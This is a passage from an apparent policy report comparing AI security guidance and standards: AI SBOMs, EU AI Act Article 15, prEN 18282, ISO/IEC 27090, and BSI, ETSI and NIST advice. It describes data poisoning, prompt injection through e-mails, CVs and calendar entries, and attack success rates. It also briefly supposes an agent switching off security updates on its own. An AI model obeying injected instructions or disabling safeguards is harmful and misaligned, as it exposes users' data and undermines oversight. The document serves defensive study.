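The AI SBOM also helps with the repair. Because the company used RepairQA for fine-tuning, the false entries have influenced the weights, so deleting the dataset will not remove their effect. The company can go back to the revision of Qwen-7B recorded in the SBOM and repeat the fine-tuning without the false entries. If they had been in the manual database, the company could have deleted them and kept the model.

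A hash that does not match is much weaker evidence. If the company had removed duplicates from RepairQA before calculating the hash, the hash would differ even if all 250 false entries remained. The company would then have to rely on the download date and the record of how it processed the data. Both could go in the field for the dataset's origin, but the agencies do not specifically ask for the date.

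The company still has to test whether the attack worked, for example by asking the chatbot about the error code. It also cannot tell from the SBOM whether RepairQA was part of Qwen-7B's original training data. Such gaps will be common because, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, many developers of the largest commercial models treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record missing information explicitly. The G7 agencies ask for this when a model's version or hash is missing, but not for datasets. In general SBOM guidance published two months later, CISA asks authors to say whether missing information is unknown or withheld.

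The agencies also do not make clear how much the company should record about its manuals. They list databases among a system's components, but their dataset cluster covers data used during "the whole life cycle of the model", and they do not say whether this includes documents that a finished model looks up. Friedman and Leiserson explicitly include such documents, which is sensible because an attacker could hide a prompt injection in one.

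### File formats and who maintains them

The agencies do not prescribe a file format for an AI SBOM, which only has to include the name of its format. CISA's general guidance identifies two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and both could describe AI models and datasets before the G7 list came out.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, leads the SPDX project. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added fields for AI. An earlier version is already an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, and ISO/IEC (2026) has a draft based on version 3.0.

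Rajbahadur and colleagues, some of whom helped develop these fields, report that 92 people took part in 82 open meetings. The group considered 103 fields and kept 36. It made only five compulsory for models and six for datasets, because practitioners objected that most organisations did not keep the detailed records required in early drafts.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, the software security non-profit. Ecma International, an industry standards organisation, maintains it as a formal standard through its committee TC54. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the second edition and covers machine-learning models.

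In the G7 list, the agencies suggest what to record, while the SPDX and CycloneDX formats determine how to write it down so that software can read it. For example, the G7 list puts a model's origins in a general description, where the heating company could write "derived from Qwen-7B". The sample entry in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* lists the base model separately, under "ancestors". A program can search that field across thousands of products much more reliably than it can interpret sentences.

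The formats also cover some subjects that the agencies left out. Both can record a model's energy use, and CycloneDX has fields for prompt templates, the fixed text that a developer puts around a user's question.

The agencies did not map their 50 fields to either format, so two suppliers may put the same information in different places. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Allan Friedman suggested this mapping as a next step.

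### Verification and changes after release

The digital signature on an AI SBOM shows who issued it, but not that the contents are true. The heating company could sign a list that omitted RepairQA, and the G7 agencies do not explain how a customer could detect the omission.

CISA's general guidance also leaves out checks of accuracy and completeness, but it mentions tools that can find unlisted components in finished software. Identifying a model's training datasets from its weights is much harder.

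Nigel Douglas of Cloudsmith, which sells supply-chain security software, argued in SecurityWeek's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* that documentation written afterwards cannot reconstruct where something came from. In the example, the company could not calculate the original RepairQA file's hash if it had kept only an edited copy. Douglas also praised the agencies for admitting that most of their clusters are difficult to measure consistently, but their text contains no such admission.

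An AI SBOM describes a system at one point in time, but the heating company's chatbot may change every day. Staff add manuals, and the translation provider may switch to another model without telling anyone. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every software version or update, but the G7 agencies do not say whether a new manual counts as an update. AI agents make it harder to keep an SBOM current because, as Friedman and Leiserson note, an agent may start up for a single task, use outside tools and then disappear.

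The working group considered adding a field for how much an AI system may decide on its own, which would help a customer estimate the damage if an attacker took it over. It left the field out and noted that countries might deal with the matter differently, for instance through safety requirements. The omission is significant because CISA and the NCSC had warned about agents with excessive permissions only 11 days earlier. The heating company could fill in every field without making clear whether its chatbot only answers questions or can also approve refunds.

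### How useful the list is as a minimum

The agencies say the elements are not mandatory or exhaustive, and that an AI SBOM "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security along the supply chain. Organisations also need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and to published security warnings. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that the list could still help companies meet some of their obligations under the AI Act.

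Outside experts mostly welcomed the list. Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the security company Cybeats, told CyberScoop that it covers 80% to 90% of what is needed and provides a clear baseline, but does not adequately cover running systems. Daniel Bardenstein, who heads Manifest Cyber, worried about how easily organisations could use it in practice. Both have built tools that generate AI SBOMs, so they know the practical problems but also stand to gain from demand for such lists.

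Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked much of the content but told CyberScoop "These aren't the minimum elements" because none is mandatory. His objection is only partly convincing, since CISA's general guidance also creates no new requirements but still sets a baseline that an SBOM should meet. A voluntary list can define a minimum if it is clear when an SBOM falls short.

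A bigger problem is that some fields are vague. Friedman told Infosecurity Magazine that many of the clusters are hard to measure or even to define consistently across organisations. In their memo, he and Leiserson give the fields for security controls and for a model's inputs and outputs as examples. One supplier could write "input filter" under security controls and another could list 40 measures, and both would have filled in the field. A customer could not tell from these entries which product was safer.

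Suppliers may also struggle to find the information. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite research showing that more than 60% of models and 70% of datasets on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing them, lack complete documentation. In a trial at one multinational software company, researchers could automatically fill in only 40% of the SPDX fields for other developers' models. That share will vary by company, but a business that relies on downloaded models will probably have to enter much of the information by hand.

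Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with 21 fields for models and datasets, in addition to an ordinary SBOM. They would add security controls later, once there is a common way to describe them. Developers, customers, researchers and government agencies would refine the list together. In the meantime, customers could require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it. A business that had bought the heating company's chatbot could then ask whether RepairQA was in it, even without receiving an AI SBOM.

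## The formal route in Europe and at ISO

The EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that show companies how to meet them. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Work on it began in October 2024, and CEN-CENELEC plans to publish it in January 2027. ISO and its partner organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), spent about four years on ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on attacks on AI systems, and published it in October 2026.

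### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants. Others are high-risk because they protect health or safety in a product that needs outside testing, such as a medical device.

Under Article 15, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The article's fifth paragraph deals with attackers. A high-risk system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against five problems:

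- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the developer uses in training
- evasion attacks
- confidentiality attacks, which extract training data, weights or other secrets from a system
- flaws in the model

The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but Article 15 sets no thresholds for compliance. A company could decide for itself what is appropriate and defend its decision to an inspector, but following a harmonised standard is safer. As the European Commission explains in its 2025 request for standards, authorities must presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it follows a harmonised standard that covers them. This applies once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal.

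Some companies can also use the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the AI Act in July 2026 to make it easier to find.

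### How JTC 21 works

The Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and revised its request in 2025. CEN-CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21, whose working group 5 deals with cybersecurity.

Countries comment and vote on the drafts through their national standards bodies, as they do with European standards at ETSI. CEN-CENELEC has members from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, so the British Standards Institution can still take part in work on a standard written for an EU law. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 partner and liaison organisations can also comment.

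The European Commission does not vote, but it sees the text at several points. JTC 21 has sent it drafts before the public enquiry, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to cite it, according to its *General FAQ*.

So far, only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the formal route. It describes the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, which is its set of internal procedures for complying with the Act. It shows how JTC 21 handles disagreement, though it does not deal specifically with attacks.

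The draft of EN 18286 failed its public enquiry, which ended in January 2026, because too few countries voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for JTC 21, reports that the committee received 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each one, and anyone who disagreed could ask the working group to reconsider. The group set aside five days in London in March for these requests. The revised text passed a second vote in June.

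| Stage | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18282, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry begins | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Enquiry ends | 22 January 2026 | Mid-July 2026 for comments in Germany and Lithuania |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | No date set |
| Adoption or publication | 12 July 2026 | Planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | No date set |

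The last two dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

#### Attempts to speed up the work

In April 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warned of delays but still expected the drafts to go out for public consultation one after another that summer. The cybersecurity draft was due to enter its enquiry on 27 August 2025 but, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), entered it more than eight months late.

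CEN-CENELEC took emergency measures in autumn 2025. On 30 September, it postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later, it asked JTC 21 to have small groups of active experts finish the late drafts, and allowed the committee to skip the formal vote on any draft that passed its enquiry.

Skipping the vote would save time, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the drafters would then deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A country that liked a draft in general but had found a serious mistake would have had to either vote against it in the enquiry or accept the mistake for the time being. EN 18286 could have been the first standard to skip the vote, but it failed its enquiry, so the drafters had to deal with the comments before publication.

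Whether prEN 18282 can skip the formal vote depends on the result of its enquiry. Even if it needs the vote, the planned date of 12 January 2027 looks realistic, because EN 18286 went from the end of its enquiry to adoption in less than six months.

### What is in prEN 18282

The draft standard prEN 18282 has at least 55 pages, compared with 16 for the draft of EN 304 223 that ETSI sent out in September 2025. It is longer mainly because JTC 21 added detailed clauses on threats, countermeasures and testing.

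The drafters ask providers to work through cybersecurity in a fixed order. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and trains it on its customers' records of past hiring decisions. The company could apply the draft as follows:

1. It describes the circumstances, including where the records come from, who can change them and which assets it needs to protect.
2. It looks for vulnerabilities and finds that it accepts customers' records without checking them.
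3. It identifies threats that could exploit this. For instance, someone could add false records that make the program favour applicants with a certain invented qualification.
4. It decides which risks are relevant. Honest applicants could lose jobs because of the false records, so this one is.
5. It chooses measures against the threat.
6. It tests them, for example by adding false records to a copy of the data and seeing whether its checks find them.
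7. It documents its decisions and test results, and tells customers what they need to know in the instructions for use.

For step 5, the draft has a separate clause on each of the five problems in Article 15, and it divides each clause into the article's five kinds of measure: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. In the example, the company could have a second employee approve new records (prevent) and could search them for unusual patterns (detect). If it found false records, it could withdraw the affected model (respond) and train a new one without them (resolve). It could also limit the consequences over time by leaving every rejection to a human recruiter (control).

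#### Prompt injection and agents

Prompt injection fits less well into this structure, because Article 15 does not mention it by name. JTC 21 defines direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides them in a document or web page. However, the clause on threats to generative AI lacks the five subdivisions and takes up about a page at most, while the other five clauses fill around 11 pages.

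If the recruitment program uses a language model, this is a weakness, because the company would find the least detail on the attack it is most likely to face. An applicant can easily hide an instruction in a CV, while only someone with access to a customer's records can poison the training data.

The draft also covers only attacks by outsiders. If an AI agent, without being manipulated, switched off security updates because they interfered with its task, the provider would have to look to the Act's rules on robustness and human oversight instead. The Five Eyes agencies' guidance on agents, published six days before prEN 18282 went to enquiry, covered both kinds of problem.

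JTC 21 leaves conventional IT security to other standards, as BSI did in AIC4. A provider could follow prEN 18282 carefully and still have its model stolen by an intruder who guessed an administrator's password.

#### Testing and room for judgement

The draft's testing clauses go further than the British code. They cover red teaming, a term that DSIT had deleted from the code, as well as resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks and leaks of confidential information. They also cover when in a system's life the provider has to test.

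One clause covers how much testers should assume an attacker knows. An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which small change to an image will fool it, while one who can only submit images has to find such a change by trial and error. The same model may therefore pass a test that assumes an attacker without the weights and fail one that assumes an attacker with them, so a test result means little unless the provider states which attacker it assumed.

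JTC 21 promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the clause on acceptance criteria for tests is shorter than a page, which leaves little room to set pass marks for systems as different as recruitment software and medical devices. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can also use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences against some attacks are immature, but it means two inspectors could reach different conclusions about the same system, the problem BSI has faced with its audit catalogues.

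The last annex lists the parts of Article 15 that the standard is meant to cover. A provider can rely on the presumption of conformity only for requirements that the standard covers.

### New deadlines for the AI Act

The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment. By late 2025, most of the standards clearly would not be ready in time. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a meeting at which the Commission called the standards "long-overdue".

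On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other help for companies. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. In the final text, the European Union says it postponed the rules mainly because both the standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act were late. Germany, for instance, passed its law on these authorities only in July 2026.

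The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It postponed the date for recruitment and similar uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

If CEN-CENELEC publishes prEN 18282 on schedule and the Commission again takes three months to cite it, companies will be able to rely on it from about April 2027. Providers of recruitment software would then have between seven and eight months to apply it. Another delay as long as the one before the enquiry would use up all of that time, and companies would have to show compliance by the fixed date without the standard, unless the Commission had adopted common specifications or lawmakers had postponed the rules again.

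The postponement also affects systems sold before the new dates. A provider that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 can generally keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until the provider significantly changes the design. The later date therefore exempts more systems in this way, and some may stay on the market for years.

The regulation also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for texts that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the EU's product laws together.

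### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026. It covers security threats specific to AI systems and is meant for organisations of any size that develop or use them. SC 27, the committee responsible for it, also maintains ISO's general information security standards.

In 2025, ISO27001security, a website for security practitioners, described the plan for the text. Each threat, such as data poisoning or model theft, would get about a page on how the attack works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. A security manager could use this to learn about a threat and start a list of countermeasures.

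The project began in 2022. The first comment period on a committee draft ended on 21 March 2024. A fuller draft followed in April 2025, and DIN took comments on it until 9 July. The text reached the final draft stage in March 2026. In *AI security standard 27090*, ISO27001security cites the project as an example of ISO's slowness, noting that it started the year ChatGPT came out, but accepts that getting so many people to agree takes effort.

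In 2024 the title referred to "security threats and failures" in AI systems, but the published title refers to "threats and compromises". The change suggests a narrower focus on attacks, like that of prEN 18282.

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it contains no requirements that an auditor could check a company against. Following it also creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. JTC 21 did, however, base the definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282 on a draft of the ISO text.

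CEN-CENELEC can adopt ISO standards as European ones, but ISO standards do not always fit EU law. For example, it has considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation. According to ETUC's newsletter, ISO/IEC 42001 was never meant to become a harmonised standard for the AI Act. EN 18286 fills that role because it covers the Act's requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies may therefore end up using one standard for customers worldwide and another for European inspectors.

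### Drafts for comment at NIST

NIST's process falls between these two routes. Like the cybersecurity agencies, NIST decides on the final text itself, but it usually publishes drafts, invites anyone to comment and holds workshops first.

NIST's main current project on the subject is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025). NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Two of the nine authors work for NIST and seven for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

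The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Many companies already use the framework, which lists results that an organisation should achieve, such as knowing what software it has. To secure its AI systems, for example, a company that already keeps an inventory of its software could add its models and training data, and would not need a separate security programme for AI.

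NIST met with interested outsiders until mid-2025, before it released the preliminary draft, and held a workshop on the draft in January 2026. According to NIST's report on the workshop, participants wanted consistent terms for AI, advice for specific risks and more examples of use. They also asked how stable the profile would be over time. Companies that have built their procedures around one version may not want a new one every year.

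NIST has been inconsistent about what comes next. On its website, it called the next version final, but in the draft it said comments would feed into an "initial public draft", which implies at least one further round. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that NIST planned this public draft for 2026.

NIST is also developing "control overlays" for AI systems, based on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security measures, or controls. An overlay selects the controls that suit a particular kind of system and adapts them. For example, an overlay for AI agents could turn a general control on user accounts into a rule about which tools an agent may use. US federal agencies already have to choose controls from the catalogue, so the overlays could affect their work more directly than the profile does.

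NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in January 2024 and revised in March 2025, gives researchers and developers common names for attacks. It sorts them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. The taxonomy does not prescribe what companies should do, but two testers can use it to check whether they have tried the same attack.

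### How long each route takes

The table compares the time from the first known date of each project to publication.

| Document | Start | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| British code of practice | Draft, 15 May 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 9 |
| G7 list for AI SBOMs | Detailed work, August 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 9 |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Meetings, by mid-2025 | Preliminary draft only, 16 December 2025 | 6 or more |
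| EN 304 223, counted from the British draft | 15 May 2024 | Adopted 8 December 2025 | 19 |
| prEN 18282 | Project, 2 October 2024 | Planned for 12 January 2027 | 27 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Project, 2022 | 14 October 2026 | 45 to 57 |

The figures somewhat overstate the agencies' speed. The British count starts from a complete draft, which DSIT had based on the 2023 guidelines, while JTC 21 and ISO started with little more than a title and a scope. The British text took 24 months from the publication of those guidelines to become a European standard, only three fewer than CEN-CENELEC plans for prEN 18282. (The start date for prEN 18282 comes from DIN, which gives 5 November 2024 on another page, but this changes the result by only a month.)

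More importantly, the British route gave companies documents they could use in the meantime. They had the guidelines from the first day, the code after 14 months and ETSI's technical specification about three months later. JTC 21's route gave them no cybersecurity text until the draft came out in May 2026, 19 months after the project began, and CEN-CENELEC warns readers not to treat the draft as a standard.

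prEN 18282 can gain a legal effect that none of the agencies' texts have. That effect comes from the Commission's request and the citation in the Official Journal, not simply from a longer procedure. ISO/IEC 27090 took the longest of all and has no such effect, and neither does EN 304 223, although national bodies voted on it.

The slower routes also give outsiders more influence. DSIT received 123 responses to its draft code, summarised them and decided alone what to change. JTC 21's editor had to propose an answer to each of the 1,288 comments on EN 18286, and critics could challenge the answers, although this is hard for the public to follow because standards projects are confidential. Most importantly, the national bodies could vote the draft down, and they did. No company or country outside the Five Eyes could have stopped the agencies' guidance on AI agents, and the G7 agencies published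 their list without a comparable vote.

The drawback of the formal route is that a standard may be out of date when it appears and is hard to correct afterwards. If the draft prEN 18282 passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, any good advice on prompt injection in the comments will not reach companies until the second edition.

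## What the documents tell an engineer to do

The agencies and standards bodies largely agree that the way to protect an AI system from prompt injection is to restrict what it can do and have a person approve its riskiest actions. They differ in how much of the design they leave to the engineer. BSI has published a guide to such attacks, while the provisions of EN 304 223 never mention prompt injection by name. BSI also acknowledges that no complete defence exists, which makes it hard to write a requirement that an auditor can check.

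### Why an e-mail assistant is hard to protect

The assistant that reads a purchasing manager's e-mail and can send messages is a good test case, because anyone who knows her address can send text that the model will read. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* mentions two similar attacks. Google's Gemini leaked data after it processed a manipulated calendar entry, and hidden instructions in an e-mail compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers information and writes reports.

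Older software has a fairly reliable defense against such tricks. If someone types a command into the name field of a well-written database program, the program treats it as plain data and doesn't execute it. Language models have no equivalent defense. The security consultancy NCC Group writes in its article *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* that an instruction to a model is more of a suggestion, and that the model's architecture gives it no means of separating instructions from data.

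BSI published its warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), in July, four months before the NCSC's guidelines came out. It describes the attack as exploiting an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications.

### From the 2023 guidelines to ETSI's examples

An engineer who followed the NCSC's 2023 guidelines would restrict the assistant's actions and, if necessary, add a fail-safe outside the model. For instance, the engineer could limit the mail server to sending one contract a day to outside addresses. The NCSC left the choice of restrictions to the engineer.

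EN 304 223 would lead to a better documented assistant, but not necessarily one with a fail-safe. Provision 5.1.2-6 limits the assistant to the permissions it needs. ETSI also requires checks on data and inputs. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the system operators, who must warn end-users. The purchasing manager should therefore learn that a supplier's e-mail could manipulate her assistant.

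The standard does not require anyone to approve messages before the assistant sends them. But if a company relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, provision 5.1.4-3 requires it to build, verify and maintain the technical measures for that oversight. An approval button that the assistant could bypass would not be enough.

ETSI's standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction. The examples in its provision on threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system) are data poisoning and two attacks that reveal information about training data. Prompt injection fits the standard's definition of an adversarial attack, which covers specially crafted inputs that lead a model to unintended results. But an engineer who worked through the provisions one by one could overlook it.

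ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which began at Kainos, is much more helpful. It works through the provisions with four invented examples, including a chatbot and a platform that offers language models to other companies. For the chatbot, it recommends validating inputs to prevent prompt injection, and suggests listing every connection to another system, with its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them.

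Another recommendation is to examine what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order. The purchasing assistant ordinarily opens contracts and sends e-mails, but sending an e-mail right after opening a contract can leak the contract. For human oversight, ETSI suggests features such as "manual release". The engineer might build an outbox that holds certain messages until the manager releases them.

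In one example, ETSI rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk if a company uses the chatbot for recruitment, but as a low risk if the chatbot summarises internal documents. The low rating makes sense only if outsiders cannot get their text into those documents, but an internal folder may well contain suppliers' PDFs. The rating should also change if the company later lets the chatbot send e-mail. The standard does require organisations to look for new risks whenever they change a system's settings.

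### BSI's guide to evasion attacks

BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice* in November 2025. BSI uses "evasion attacks" for attempts to manipulate a finished large language model (LLM) through its inputs, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injection.

Paganini (2025) reports in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* that the guide is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run a ready-made model such as OpenAI's GPT. Most organisations with an e-mail assistant run such a model. They can't retrain it, but they can decide what it reads, what it may do and who checks it.

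BSI compiled known defences from public sources and organised them systematically, rather than developing new ones, according to the abstract in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). BSI notes that attackers can vary their goal, their method, how they disguise the text, where it enters the system and which component they target. It therefore concentrates on countermeasures and robust design.

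An engineer would start with a risk analysis and use BSI's checklist to choose countermeasures. BSI also suggests a baseline, and ayedo's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a company blog post, names three measures in it:

- **Minimal privileges for actions.** The assistant could draft replies and file messages, but have no permission to set up automatic forwarding.
- **Structured prompts.** The engineer could put each incoming e-mail in a marked section of the prompt, apart from the company's own instructions.
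- **Labels and reasoning for data and actions.** This presumably means marking where a text came from and having the model give reasons for what it does. The assistant might label a stranger's e-mail as untrusted.

Only the first of these measures still works once an attacker has manipulated the model. Structured prompts and labels make an attack harder, but the model can ignore a label as it can any other text.

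The guide also contains measures that do not rely on the model behaving as intended. According to Paganini, BSI recommends that users confirm actions before the system carries them out, and that organisations run risky functions in a sandbox (an isolated environment). Other measures are filters for malicious content, retrieving information only from trusted sources, monitoring for unusual behaviour, adversarial testing and staff training. BSI shows in several use cases how to build the countermeasures into a system.

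BSI writes that there is currently "no single bullet proof solution for mitigating evasion attacks", as The Decoder quotes it. Paganini reports that even combined measures do not guarantee immunity, and BSI says only in its announcement that they can make attacks more difficult or reduce the damage. The engineer therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and BSI leaves that decision to each organisation.

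### The German-French design principles

BSI wrote a shorter paper with ANSSI in 2025 on applying "zero trust" to language models. Zero trust is a security approach in which no user, device or program gets access just because it is already inside the network. Every request must be justified, even one from a company's own AI assistant.

ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarizes a paper meant to make IT professionals aware of the risks. It lists three of the paper's recommendations: limiting the system's access rights to what it needs, making its decisions transparent, and having people supervise critical decisions.

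To follow the first recommendation, the engineer could give the purchasing assistant its own account instead of letting it use the manager's. If an attacker took over the assistant, the company could block its account without locking the manager out.

For transparency, the engineer could record which messages the assistant read before each action. If the assistant then tried to send out a contract, security staff could trace the attempt to a particular supplier's e-mail. This record is better evidence than the model's own account of its reasons, which an attacker who controls the model can also influence. BSI has warned about the limits of software-generated explanations.

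NCC Group takes limited rights further, arguing that the functions available to a model should change with the data it receives. For example, after opening a message from an unknown sender, the assistant could lose the ability to send anything outside the company until the manager starts a new task. Under EN 304 223, an assistant that sometimes needs to send outside messages may have that permission all the time. The disadvantage of NCC Group's approach is that the assistant could no longer answer new customers by itself.

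### What each document leaves open

The agentic AI guidance, written by six agencies including the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, would have the engineer hold high-impact actions for approval. On a strict reading, it would have the engineer keep the assistant out of the purchasing manager's mailbox altogether.

JTC 21 wrote prEN 18282 for high-risk AI systems, and an ordinary office assistant is not usually one. An engineer who used the draft anyway would produce a threat analysis and documented tests, but would find little in it about prompt injection.

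| Document | What the engineer still has to decide |
|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | Which actions to restrict, and whether a fail-safe outside the model is necessary |
| EN 304 223 | Which attacks the assistant must withstand, and whether a person approves its messages |
| ETSI's guide | How serious prompt injection is for this particular use |
| BSI's guide to evasion attacks | Which measures to add to the baseline, and how much risk to accept |
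| BSI and ANSSI's design principles | Which decisions are critical enough for human supervision |
| Agentic AI guidance | Which tasks are low-risk and which actions are high-impact |
| prEN 18282 | Which measures against prompt injection to use, and when they are adequate |

Nearly all of these decisions depend on the particular assistant, so the engineer has to make them and no agency could have done so in advance. But the agencies could have given worked examples of these decisions for an e-mail assistant. A small company without a security specialist would probably learn more from one such example than from another list of principles.

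### How well the defences work

*Sicherheit und Ethik*, part of a German series on prompt engineering, cites two measurements of how often attacks succeed. In tests by Anthropic, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent that operates a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that experienced attackers given ten attempts got past the best-defended models about half the time. The figures concern different systems and attacks, so comparing them does not show how much the safeguards helped. The rates may be quite different for newer models.

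The number of attempts matters a great deal for e-mail because an attacker can send many messages at almost no cost. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Even with a filter that lets through only 1% of attacks, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

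Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one message will often resist similar ones, and the company may notice the attack and block the sender. The true figure could therefore be much lower, but a filter alone is still weak protection against a persistent attacker.

Defences can do much better on a narrow task. Akdemir and Levy (2025), who work for the job site Indeed, studied attacks on a model that extracts structured information from text, where the attacker tried to change a single numerical label. Their countermeasures achieved 100% robustness against the attacks they investigated, but the researchers did not test the more complicated case of an attacker who changes several fields at once.

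The result doesn't carry over to an assistant that writes free text and chooses recipients, and a new type of attack might succeed even on the narrow task. But it fits the agencies' advice to limit what an AI system does. An engineer could apply that advice by splitting the purchasing assistant in two, with one part that only extracts prices from suppliers' messages and cannot send anything.

The success rates and the Indeed study don't measure how well human approval works. In principle it helps a lot, because the attacker has to get past both the model and the manager. If an attempt fools the model 17.8% of the time and the manager wrongly approves one malicious message in 20, the attack succeeds about 0.9% of the time. If she approves messages without reading them, the rate rises back towards 17.8%. Research on how carefully people check such requests would therefore be at least as useful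 to the agencies as further tests of filters.

### Two provisions and how to test them

A requirement is testable if different people can check it and reach the same result. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* requires drafters to write standards so that others can assess whether something conforms to them. This is CEN's policy, so it applies to prEN 18282 and not to ETSI's EN 304 223, but the ETSI standard illustrates the difference between testable and untestable requirements.

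Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of model components. This is easy to check, because any two auditors who compare a component with its published hash will get the same result without having to judge how good the model is.

Checking a component's hash has little to do with prompt injection. A model whose hash matches perfectly can still obey every instruction it finds in an e-mail. If the company rents its model over the internet, there may be no downloadable component to check. Hashes also work best for files that stay the same, and a mailbox changes with every message. Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, warns that verifying the integrity of AI systems will not be straightforward because the data always changes.

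Provision 5.1.2-2 is much more relevant. It requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". But nobody can check this as written, because ETSI doesn't specify which attacks an auditor should try, how many times to try them or how often they can succeed before the system fails the requirement.

Under a strict reading of the provision, every e-mail assistant would fail, since no complete defence exists. ETSI recognises in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. A looser reading would let a company comply by showing that its engineers had thought about attacks. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible committee, went further than the standard can support when he said in a press release by ETSI (2026) that organisations "can have full confidence" in AI systems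 that are resilient and secure by design.

#### Testing the model and testing the software around it

An auditor could send the assistant 300 e-mails with hidden instructions. Even if none succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have the 63% chance calculated above. The auditor would also learn little about kinds of attack not included in the test.

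Ordinary software around the model is easier to test. If the company requires approval for any message to an unknown address, the auditor can replace the model with a simple script that tries to send 1,000 such messages without approval. If even one gets out, the system fails the test. The auditor doesn't need to know the latest attacks, because the test assumes that an attacker already controls the model.

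#### What TS 104 216 adds

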